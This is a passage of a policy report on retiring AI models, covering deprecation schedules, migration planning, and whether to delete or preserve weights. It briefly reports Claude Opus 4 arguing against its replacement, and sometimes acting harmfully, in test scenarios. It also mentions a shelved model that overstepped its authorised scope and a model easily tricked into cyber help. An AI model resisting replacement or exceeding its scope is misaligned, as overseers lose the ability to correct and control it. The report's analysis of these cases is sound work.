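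Manage 2.4 covers who may bypass or switch off a system that doesn't perform as intended, and how. NIST's reasons for doing so include the end of the system's lifetime, risks above the organisation's tolerance, and an imminent risk that nobody can fix in time. NIST suggests setting the thresholds for a shutdown beforehand, preserving evidence, looking for the root cause, and deciding what a corrected system must achieve before it returns to use. The Generative AI Profile adds a plan for telling people why the system is being withdrawn, what they can use instead, and whom to contact.

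Manage 4.1 makes decommissioning part of the plan for monitoring a system after launch. Its suggested actions include simulated attacks at set intervals, which matter for old models because attackers keep inventing methods that the developer's original tests did not cover.

The Generative AI Profile also lists "Users' emotional entanglement" with AI among the factors to consider when decommissioning a system, alongside data leaks, data retention, dependencies and the use of open-source models. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024), a commentary on the draft, recommends processes and procedures to deal with it, but the final text on decommissioning only suggests considering it. NIST mentions emotional entanglement again under Govern 1.3, as something to weigh when deciding how risky a system is. This is the more useful place for it, because a company that expects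 users to become attached to a chatbot can plan how to withdraw it before anyone starts using it.

A developer can't decommission systems that other people have built with released or leaked weights, as Barrett and colleagues point out in their guidance on Govern 1.7.

### Sixty days to replace a model

Suppose the claims company learns on Monday, March 1, that the developer will withdraw its model on Friday, April 30. The company could divide up the sixty days like this:

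| Dates | Work | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–5 | Find every product, script and supplier that uses the model; tell the insurers | A named person responsible for each use |
| March 8–19 | Run the 300 test claims through the old model, the developer's suggested replacement and the backup from another developer | Errors, cost and speed for each |
| March 22–April 2 | Adjust instructions and settings, then repeat the test; start saving records | No more than 20 wrong suggestions |
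| April 5–16 | Run the replacement alongside the old model on current claims, showing adjusters only the old model's suggestions | A review of every case where the two disagree |
| April 19 | Choose the replacement, the backup or manual work | A written decision by the named manager |
| April 20–29 | Move one insurer at a time, with the old model still available | Saved records that somebody has opened and checked |
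| April 30 | Cancel access keys and remove the old model from the software | No remaining requests to it |

The search in the first week has to go beyond the assistant's own code. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends also looking for the model's name in scheduled scripts, configuration files and the separate systems where companies keep passwords and settings. The company can also check its search against the monthly bill. If the bill includes 3,000 requests it can't account for, the company has missed at least one place where the model is used.

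The total number of errors doesn't show whether the replacement fails on different claims. Say the old model gets 12 of the 300 claims wrong and the replacement gets 11 wrong, but eight of those 11 are claims the old model got right. The replacement looks slightly better, but the adjusters have learned where the old model tends to fail and won't be looking for the new mistakes. The company should show them the eight claims before the switch.

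Cost and settings can change too. According to TecAdmin, a company that follows OpenAI's advice to replace GPT-5 mini with GPT-6.1 Terra will pay $1.00 instead of $0.25 per million input tokens and $5.00 instead of $2.00 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Terra also lacks GPT-5's "minimal" setting, which kept the model's reasoning before each answer short. A program that still uses this setting may get an error even though the new model is working.

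The company should save its records by April 30, because it can never run the old model after that date. If a claimant disputes a refusal in July, the company will have only what it saved. The records for each claim should include the claim itself, the similar cases that the assistant retrieved, the model version, the instructions, the suggestion and the adjuster's decision. The company should also keep the complete test results for the old model. But it shouldn't keep everything forever, because the files contain medical reports. The company and the insurers would set a deletion date that satisfies the law and allows time for disputes, and suspend deletion for any claim still in dispute.

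If the replacement gets more than 20 claims wrong after adjustment, the company uses the other developer's model. If that fails too, adjusters read the claims themselves, as they would in an outage, but this could last for months, while an outage might last a day. If the assistant handles 2,000 claims a week and each takes an extra 15 minutes by hand, the insurers need another 500 hours of work a week, or about 13 full-time adjusters. They can't hire and train that many people in the last ten days of April, so the company should warn them in the first week that they might have to.

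### Deprecation schedules

Developers publish the dates on which they will retire models on what they call deprecation pages. TecAdmin compared three of these in November 2026:

| Developer | Dates | What happens to requests afterwards | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually six months' notice for generally available models | They fail | Some older models, including GPT-5.5, had no shutdown date by December |
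| Anthropic | Tentative dates for some models, "not sooner than" dates for others | They fail | Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates for Claude |
| Google | Earliest possible dates | They fail, or for some models go to a newer one | Two Gemini 2.5 models switch automatically from December 1, 2026 |

In 2025, Anthropic promised on its deprecation page to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, about a third of OpenAI's usual period. That is enough for the claims company if little goes wrong, but it would be tight for a hospital that needs a regulator's approval for each new version.

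Google's rerouting is convenient for a small website because it keeps the site working even if the owner never reads the notice. For the claims company, rerouting would be worse than an error, because an error would start the fallback within an hour, while a rerouted request would let a model untested on claims make suggestions to adjusters. The company can protect itself by checking which model produced each answer and stopping if the name changes.

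A developer's recommended replacement can change even during a six-month notice period. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI's suggested replacements for the GPT-5 family on November 13 included GPT-6.1 Sol. By early December, about ten days before GPT-5 was due to shut down, the recommended replacement for it was GPT-6.2 Sol. A company that had already tested GPT-6.1 Sol would probably do better to keep it, if it remained available, than to test another model. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to close on November 30, eleven days before the GPT-5 shutdown. Any company that planned to use the dashboard to compare GPT-5 with its replacement needed to finish by then or build its own test.

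These calendars list dates and replacements but don't schedule retesting for old models still in service. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most natural place for such tests because they should cover old models as well as new ones, though that doesn't guarantee new adversarial testing of each. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies again when the company significantly changes how it offers a model, but a new attack method doesn't obviously count as such a change.

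### Retirement and the frontier frameworks

Based on the deprecation pages, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate at least "coverage only in another company document" on the four-point scale. The schedules do not support any rating for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. For example, Amazon's dates for Claude on its cloud platform are terms for hosting another developer's model.

A frontier framework is unlikely to include a minimum notice period or a list of records to preserve, because its safeguards become stricter as models become more capable, and a retiring model is usually less capable than its replacement. Withdrawal fits the framework better as an emergency measure. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for withdrawing a model and substituting a less capable one if the original had crossed a capability threshold and temporary measures couldn't reduce the risk enough. This would protect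 the public from a dangerous model, but the measure included no guidance on how a hospital or an insurer should manage the change.

A policy on catastrophic risk can reasonably leave out ordinary retirement dates, because they change every few weeks and customers already know where to find them. Emergency retirement is harder to leave to a deprecation page, because the developer has to decide how much disruption it will accept to stop a dangerous model, and customers need to know that decision in advance.

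### Four withdrawals

A deployer's best response depends on why it is losing the model. The table gives the usual pattern, though a particular contract or court order may differ.

| Reason | Likely warning | Who loses access | Fallback most likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirement | Weeks or months | Everyone on that service | The developer's newer model |
| Safety | Possibly none | Everyone, or users of one dangerous function | An older model or another developer's |
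| Legal | Whatever the court or regulator allows | Users in one country or industry, or everyone | A model that the order doesn't cover |
| Commercial | Whatever the contract provides | One customer and its users | The same model from another seller, if the terms permit it |

**GPT-4o.** OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but developers can use the last versions until January 14, 2027. The users most likely to be emotionally attached to the model therefore lost it about eleven months before developers will. NIST had named the risk from emotional attachment a year before the first removal, and a few weeks' notice would have been an easy way to reduce it.

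OpenAI now at least announces when it will retire a model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on December 23, 2026. OpenAI said it will generally retire models that are "two generations back" once it has introduced new ones, to free computing power for more capable models. Users can therefore tell roughly which model will go next, but how long they have depends on how quickly OpenAI releases the next one.

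OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, but software developers could still use it in December, with no shutdown date. A deployer therefore needs more than a headline about a "retired" model before acting. The claims company would have wasted weeks by starting an emergency migration after reading about the ChatGPT change. However, an employee who used GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT to draft letters to claimants would have lost access to it, and a company inventory that covered only software might not include that use.

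The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted about 18 days, and no retirement calendar would have helped a deployer prepare for it. If the claims company had started its sixty-day migration plan on the day of the suspension, it would still have been comparing test results on day 18. It would have needed a backup it had already tested. It would also have needed a rule for going back, because customers who had moved to another model would face a second change when Fable 5 returned. Following NIST's suggestion to set criteria for redeployment, the company could require Fable 5 to pass the 300-claim test before any adjuster saw its suggestions again.

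**Cursor.** Elon Musk's SpaceX finished buying the maker of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it made the decision because it doubted SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given that other Musk companies had broken contracts. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the maximum notice in the contract, 76 days, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Cursor could choose an earlier date.

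Cursor was fairly well placed to cope. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic. Developers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. These alternatives work in a commercial dispute because the model is still running, but they would have been little use if OpenAI had switched it off everywhere.

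OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off on November 12, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The tool, by then called Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained access to Astra, under stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. A business that had moved its programmers to another model by early November couldn't have known in August that the two companies would settle, and its tested alternative will still be useful if they fall out again.

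### Long notice and fast shutdown

Long notice gives deployers time to find problems before their customers do, but it can also keep a model with weaker safeguards in use. GPT-5.6 Sol was much easier than Astra to trick into giving forbidden cyber help. One user quoted by TechRadar complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research. That user may well be defending computers, but an attacker would want the model kept for the same reason.

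Shutting down a model suddenly can also harm the people who depend on it. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent referrals, switching it off at noon may delay treatment that afternoon. A developer will hesitate to shut down a model if it knows that thousands of businesses have no alternative. Deployers who keep a tested fallback therefore protect themselves and make it easier for the developer to act quickly when a model turns out to be dangerous.

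A retirement plan can set different terms for ordinary retirements and emergencies. In an ordinary retirement, the developer would promise a minimum notice period and keep the old model available while customers test the new one. In an emergency, the developer would reserve the right to withdraw the model immediately. It would publish in advance the kinds of event that justify this, such as the discovery of a reliable way around the safeguards against biological weapons, and name the person who makes the decision. The Generative AI Profile already suggests specific criteria for deactivation and a procedure for escalating incidents.

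A developer might use the emergency clause without an emergency, for instance to free computing power or punish a competitor. This would be harder if the developer had to give customers the reason promptly and have someone outside the company review it afterwards. The developer might have to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could still say whether it had acted for safety, legal or commercial reasons.

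Often the developer can also limit the shutdown to the dangerous part. If the problem is hacking by agents, the developer could block the model's access to outside tools but still let it summarise insurance claims. If the danger is in particular accounts, it could suspend those first. OpenAI's original plan for Cursor was a commercial version of this approach, since Cursor would keep the existing models for 76 days but get no new ones. Partial measures are a poor choice when the developer doesn't yet understand the problem, because a function left running may turn out to be the dangerous one.

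Deployers also need to prepare for both. The claims company's sixty-day plan is for a retirement with notice, and its one-hour switch to another developer's model is for everything else. The switch should work without help from the original developer, whose staff will be busy during an emergency. The company rehearses the switch twice a year, and it could leave the backup running for a week each time instead of an hour. It would then find out whether the backup can handle a Monday morning's claims and whether the insurers' adjusters can work with it.

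## Should the weights of a retired or dangerous model be deleted or kept?

NIST leans towards keeping a retired model's weights. It warns against indiscriminate deletion and says retired models may stay in the inventory alongside active ones. Anthropic's policy, until the company rewrote it in February 2026, was to delete weights it could not adequately protect.

NIST objects to careless deletion and Anthropic planned to delete only as a last resort, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. But they suit different models. If a bank destroys the model it used to score loan applications, it may have nothing to show a regulator who asks about discrimination, while a thief could do little harm with that model. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, theft may be a much greater danger than the loss of evidence.

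### Anthropic's deletion clause

Under version 2.2 of its policy in 2025, if Anthropic trained a model that needed the ASL-3 security standard before the standard was ready, it would first look for an interim measure that gave the same assurance more quickly or simply. One example was moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the measure, and had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no interim measure reduced the risk enough, the policy was "we will delete model weights". Anthropic expected deletion to be rare, because an interim measure would usually be available.

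This rates as a specific commitment on the four-point scale, although the clause set no deadline, did not list the copies to be destroyed, and left Anthropic to judge whether an interim measure was adequate. The reasoning was that a model can be too dangerous to store, even if nobody outside the company uses it. California's disclosure law similarly defines catastrophic risk to cover a developer's storage of a model as well as its use.

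The deletion clause probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024, because Anthropic's changelog lists no change to it in versions 2.1 or 2.2. Version 3.4 does not contain it. Anthropic almost certainly dropped it in the February 2026 rewrite, but the changelog doesn't mention the removal. The entry for that version only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in circumstances that depend on its competitors, for instance if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A delay has no effect on weights that already exist. The Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model and some models used inside the company, so Anthropic could leave out a model that it has fully retired and keeps in storage. Its general description of how it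 secures weights would presumably still apply to that model.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken theirs. The paper discusses the rewrite as a whole, but Anthropic might never have carried out the deletion clause in particular, because a frontier model is extremely expensive to train and an isolated network costs little by comparison. Still, the threat of deletion could have been useful inside the company, because a research team that might lose its model has a strong reason to let the security team finish its work first.

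### Pausing, withdrawing and locking up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that frontier frameworks differ, for example, in whether they include deleting weights or only pausing development. Commitments to pause are more common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists commitments to halt development among the policies' shared elements, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes responses that range from restricting access to pausing development or deployment.

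A later edition of METR's *Common Elements* quotes eleven developers, including all seven in this comparison, on how they would secure weights. None of those passages provides for destroying the weights, but that doesn't prove that the other developers have no such plan. Anthropic's version 2.2 has a deletion clause, in a different part of the policy from the passage METR quotes.

The passages describe how developers would secure a very dangerous model they kept. Meta would limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Microsoft says security for models at its critical risk level needs further work and would probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

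A pause stops the developer from building a more dangerous model, and a withdrawal stops customers from using the existing one, but neither prevents theft of the weights. A developer that promises only to pause therefore relies entirely on its security to prevent theft for as long as it keeps the weights.

### Finding every copy

To delete a model, a developer has to know where it is. A large model normally exists in many places:

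| Copy | Where it may be | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints, the snapshots a developer saves during training | Research storage | The last few may be almost as capable as the finished model |
| Copies that answer requests | The developer's and cloud hosts' servers | The developer may have compressed them, so the files look different |
| Backups | Separate storage, often in another region | Engineers design backup systems to prevent deletion |
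| Partners' copies | Cloud hosts, testers, government customers | The developer has to rely on the partner's word |
| Fine-tuned versions | Customers' accounts, internal research teams | A full copy contains nearly all of the original's abilities |
| Distilled models, trained on the original's answers | Smaller or cheaper products | They have some of its abilities but none of its files |

Some fine-tuned versions are easier to deal with because they stop working when the developer deletes the original weights. Many fine-tuning services save only a small file of changes, called an adapter, which is useless without those weights.

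A developer can search its storage for exact copies of a model's weights by computing a short digital fingerprint of each file. A compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so the developer also has to look for very large files that nobody can explain. Limiting the number of copies from the start is much easier. Anthropic's baseline security standard in version 2.2 required strict protocols for copies of weights on company networks and restricted storage to approved systems.

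NIST covers erasure in a separate guide, Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which it revised in 2025. The guide describes three strengths of erasure. An organisation can "clear" a drive by overwriting it with ordinary commands, which defeats ordinary recovery software, "purge" it with methods that would also defeat a well-equipped laboratory, or destroy it by shredding, melting or burning. The organisation then checks the result and fills in a certificate that records the device, the method and the person responsible.

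A developer that has encrypted the weights can purge them quickly by destroying the encryption key. Every copy that depends on that key then becomes unreadable, including copies on a cloud host's drives, which the developer can't physically destroy itself. Amazon says in its framework that it encrypts intermediate checkpoints and temporary local copies, which would make this method practical. But the method fails if somebody has a spare key or an unencrypted copy, and a server has to decrypt the weights whenever it runs the model.

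NIST wrote the guide for storage devices that an organisation has already identified. It doesn't help a developer find a checkpoint that a researcher copied to another cluster. An auditor can inspect the inventory, access logs and certificates, and try to load the model from its former locations. These checks can provide good evidence that the known copies are gone, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

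The developer also has to decide which related models to delete, and this depends on why it is deleting the model. If the danger is knowledge of biological weapons, the developer should also delete any distilled model that learned the same knowledge. If the danger is a harmful behavior that arose late in training, the developer may be able to keep the base model, which is produced by the first and most expensive stage of training, before training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

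Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. If a developer builds its next model on the same base as a shelved one, deleting the shelved model would achieve little, because the new model would have most of the same abilities. Reusing the base could still be reasonable if the problem came from later training, but the developer would have to test the new model for the same problem.

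### Released and stolen weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people could still get the model. Barrett and colleagues' point about decommissioning under Govern 1.7 applies equally to deletion, so for an open-weight model the decision has to come before release.

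Unlike the theft of a physical object, the theft of weights leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may not notice it. If a developer does discover a theft, deleting its own copy would usually be a mistake, because the thief's copy would be unaffected and the developer would lose the best means of finding out what the thief can do with it. With its own copy, the developer can attack the model as the thief might, warn the likely targets, and test whether their defences work.

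### What stored weights are good for

Keeping a model's weights makes it possible to test what the model would have done in a different case, which even good records cannot show. Suppose a claimant argues that the claims company's assistant recommended refusing her claim because of her postcode. The company's records contain her claim and the recommendation. If the developer still has the weights, it can rerun the claim with only the postcode changed, and do the same for a hundred other claims. Without the weights, an investigator would have to look for a pattern in past decisions, which is slower and may be inconclusive.

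Stored weights would also help a developer investigate poisoned training data. If a data vendor admits in 2028 that somebody planted a trigger phrase in a batch it sold in 2026, the developer can try the phrase on every model it trained on that batch, including retired ones. Retired models are worth testing because their output, such as code written for customers, may still be in use.

Deleting a model doesn't undo its past decisions. NIST's reading list for Govern 1.7 includes *The Algorithmic Imprint*, a 2022 paper by Upol Ehsan and colleagues about the algorithm that graded British A-level exams in 2020, when the pandemic prevented students from sitting them. The authorities abandoned the algorithm after protests, but Ehsan and colleagues found that it continued to affect students and teachers in Bangladesh, where many schools use the same exams.

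Researchers need old models to check each other's results. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early code-writing model. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred research papers had used it, and that nobody would be able to reproduce their results. OpenAI then kept the model available to researchers. It needed the weights to do this, and to restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT in 2025.

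To run an old language model, the developer needs its weights, its tokenizer, the software that runs the model, and the system prompt. In ten years, hardware that can run that software may be hard to find. If nobody has tested the archive since 2026, it may not work when an investigator asks for it.

### Anthropic's preservation promise

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released and every model it used significantly inside the company from then on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but that work remained on finding practical ways to keep old models accessible.

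Anthropic has two familiar reasons for keeping weights, research and the users who value a particular model, and two more unusual ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical way to argue. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to behave like this if retirement is less final. It also suggests, "most speculatively", that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

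The safety argument depends on whether information about the promise changes a model's behaviour, and the announcement includes no test of this. The welfare argument is harder to evaluate. If a model has interests, deleting it might do serious, irreversible harm, and storage is a cheap precaution. But a stored model isn't running, so it is unclear how storage would benefit it unless somebody runs it again.

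Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic acted on both requests. It acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that the context of an interview and a model's confidence in the company can bias the model's answers.

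That update extended the original promise for one model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to software developers. It also gave the model a newsletter, after the model said in its interview that it would like to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every future model. The cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, and Anthropic says it can't keep all of them available.

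For sixteen weeks, from November 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic had promised both to keep its released models for the life of the company and to delete weights it couldn't secure. Neither promise included an exception for the other. A conflict was unlikely, because storing the weights on an isolated network would normally have satisfied both, and the deletion clause mattered most for models Anthropic had not yet released. But if Anthropic had found that it could not protect a model it had already released, it would have had to break one of the promises.

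Since the rewrite, only the promise to preserve weights remains. On the four-point scale, it counts as coverage in another company document. It doesn't cover a model that Anthropic trains, finds too dangerous, and never puts to significant use, so an outsider can't learn from either document what would happen to those weights. The promise also doesn't cover what happens if the company ends. Weights are valuable, and in a bankruptcy creditors might want to sell them to a buyer with worse security.

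### The risk of theft over time

Storage itself costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes for each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes,

which fits on a drive that anyone can buy in a shop. If online storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, one copy costs $40 a month. The expense is in protecting it, with guarded buildings, monitoring and staff who check who has access. A developer with newer models to protect already pays for most of this, so an old model adds little to the bill unless it needs a separate system.

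The risk of theft grows with time. Assume that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody steals the weights, and that this chance stays constant. The chance of at least one theft in ten years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

At 1 per cent a year, the cumulative probability over fifty years is about 39 per cent, which matters for a promise that lasts as long as the company. The 1 per cent rate is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, and no evidence supports it. At 0.1 per cent a year, the ten-year probability would be about 1 per cent.

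The harm from a theft probably also declines as the model ages. An old model becomes less attractive to a thief once anyone can download a better one. If we also assume that the harm from a theft halves every year, the expected harm over ten years is about 2 per cent of what a theft would cause today, instead of nearly 10 per cent. About 97 per cent of that expected harm comes in the first five years.

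Deleting a model after keeping it for five years in case of investigations would add very little safety, because most of the danger has passed by then, and it would remove the remaining benefits of the archive. The developer would do better to spend its effort protecting the weights in the early years. But if the danger doesn't fall over time, for instance because the model has a rare ability that developers have deliberately kept out of every open-weight model, deletion would still be worthwhile after five years, or after twenty.

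Deleting an old model also does little to reduce the risk from theft if the developer keeps a more capable one on the same servers, since a thief who gets in will probably take that one. The strongest candidate for deletion is a model that the developer has no plans to use and that is much more dangerous than anything it currently sells.

### Deletion by order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models for a different reason, to stop them from profiting from data they should not have had. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had already filed for bankruptcy, to delete any algorithms that came from data it had harvested from Facebook users.

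A 2021 FTC settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete algorithms it had developed from customers' images and tell third parties to do the same. That instruction covers partners' copies, which Anthropic's deletion clause didn't mention.

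These models were small and had narrow purposes. A frontier model learns from trillions of words, and if a small part of that text turned out to be illegal, an order to delete the whole model would also affect thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* nevertheless asked for the destruction of GPT models trained on its articles. In May 2025 a judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve records of its models' output that it would otherwise have deleted. A developer in a lawsuit may therefore have to keep evidence for years before a court decides whether the model itself must be deleted.

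### Sealed storage with a review date

Anthropic's isolated network was already a compromise, and a developer could go further for a model it no longer runs. It could encrypt one complete copy, store it on drives with no network connection in a guarded building, and delete all other copies. It could also split the key among five people so that any three could open the archive together. Then one dishonest employee couldn't steal the model, and the developer wouldn't lose it if one of the five died or forgot a password.

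If archiving the weights this way reduced the assumed yearly chance of theft from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would remove most of the risk over ten years and keep nearly all of the benefits. An investigation might have to wait a few days for the weights. The archive would be no use in an outage, but a retired model shouldn't serve as an emergency backup anyway. The developer would need to copy the archive to new drives every few years, because drives fail.

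Microsoft's suggested limit on data transfers could protect weights that have to stay on a working network. At 10 megabits a second, the speed of a slow home connection, copying 2 terabytes takes about 18 days. This gives the security team some time to notice the theft, but the limit doesn't stop a thief from carrying out a drive.

A review date keeps the archive from becoming permanent by default. When the developer seals the model, it would record why it is keeping the model and set a date, perhaps two years later, to reconsider. It would then check whether the model is still needed for a lawsuit or investigation, whether anyone can now download something equally capable, and whether the archive can still be opened. EU rules require some developers to protect weights until they delete them, but don't specify who should decide whether to keep or delete them. It would be better to involve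 someone outside the team that trained the model, since that team is likely to have ideas for using it again.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of released models, so it would need an exception before it could delete one at such a review. The exception might cover only a model that is unusually dangerous and that Anthropic can't protect even by storing its weights offline. This would make the promise slightly less reassuring to users, and to any model whose behaviour depends on it, but few models would meet both conditions.

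## Do laws, standards and other company documents fill the gaps?

The law helps deployers most, since in the EU they have a right to information about the models they build on. It does much less about a developer's suppliers and almost nothing about the ordinary retirement of models. The EU's rules on stored weights cover how long a developer must protect them but not whether it should destroy them.

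| Law or standard | Who has to follow it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Applied from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Applied from January 17, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
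| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to be certified | Published December 2023 |

General-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT models, can do many different tasks. Their developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. According to the European Commission, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all these developers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that doesn't sign the Code, as Meta decided not to in 2025, must still comply with the Act and show it another way.

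California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act has the same basic design, but requires developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

### Suppliers

None of the AI laws in the table requires a frontier developer to plan for a supplier's failure, which is the subject of Govern 6.2. They affect suppliers indirectly. The AI Act requires the developer to document where its training data came from and to publish a summary of that data. The developer needs information from its data vendors to do this, so it has a good reason to require records in its purchase contracts. Those records would also help it trace a poisoned batch of data, but the published summary is too general for an outsider to trace one.

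A developer of a model with systemic risk must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, even if it rents servers from a cloud host. In California, the published framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and uses outside assessors, but it need not mention data vendors or software libraries.

The AI Act has a more direct rule for suppliers of components to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier and the system's builder must agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. This rule won't apply before December 2027, and it exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. It therefore wouldn't bind the volunteers who maintain the claims company's library. It probably wouldn't bind the data broker either, because the insurance entry on the high-risk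 list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, not the handling of claims.

DORA sets much stricter rules for EU insurers. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For important functions, they must also have an exit plan and contracts that require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. If an insurer relies on the claims assistant for an important function, it will pass these demands on to the claims company, which will then need similar terms from the model developer. DORA comes close to making Govern 6.2 compulsory, but only for one industry, and it puts the duty on the customer.

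ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It has 38 controls, several of which concern third parties. Under the controls, an organisation divides responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, its partners and its customers, checks that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, and records the provenance of its data. Outside auditors verify that these processes exist, whereas no one does this for the AI RMF. But an organisation can leave out controls if it justifies the omission, and confirming that it has a good process for recording provenance does not establish that the data is clean. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification.

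NIST's newer publications contain more about suppliers than these laws do, but they are not binding. In November 2026, NIST published a report on its May workshop about AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, participants stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources, infrastructure and third-party dependencies. They pointed out that developers, resellers and cloud hosts may control the technical records a customer needs after an incident, and they wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence.

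A clause on evidence might have helped the claims company in the week its assistant's errors rose from 12 to 30, because it would have required the developer to keep, and perhaps share, a record of its changes. For now these are only the participants' recommendations. NIST plans guidance on AI supply-chain incidents, among other subjects, but MeriTalk reports that it has set no deadlines.

Two other NIST drafts cover parts of the supply chain. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) reports that the draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 encourages companies to include AI supply chains in their cybersecurity planning. A draft on AI data centres treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that it places more emphasis on the operators' obligations. Mondaq also expects that the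 final text may be adopted in procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. A cloud host could then have to follow it even though NIST calls it voluntary.

On November 9, 2026, NIST also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to limit them, open for comment until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents. An earlier edition already covered data poisoning and supply-chain attacks, according to the OECD. A taxonomy creates no duties, but shared definitions make contracts easier to write. For example, if the claims company requires its data broker to report any "poisoning", the two need to agree in advance on what the word covers.

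### Incidents during training and testing

Govern 6.2 of the AI RMF does not cover warning outsiders whose systems a model has entered, a gap exposed by the attacks of summer 2026. On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices that partly fill this gap. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

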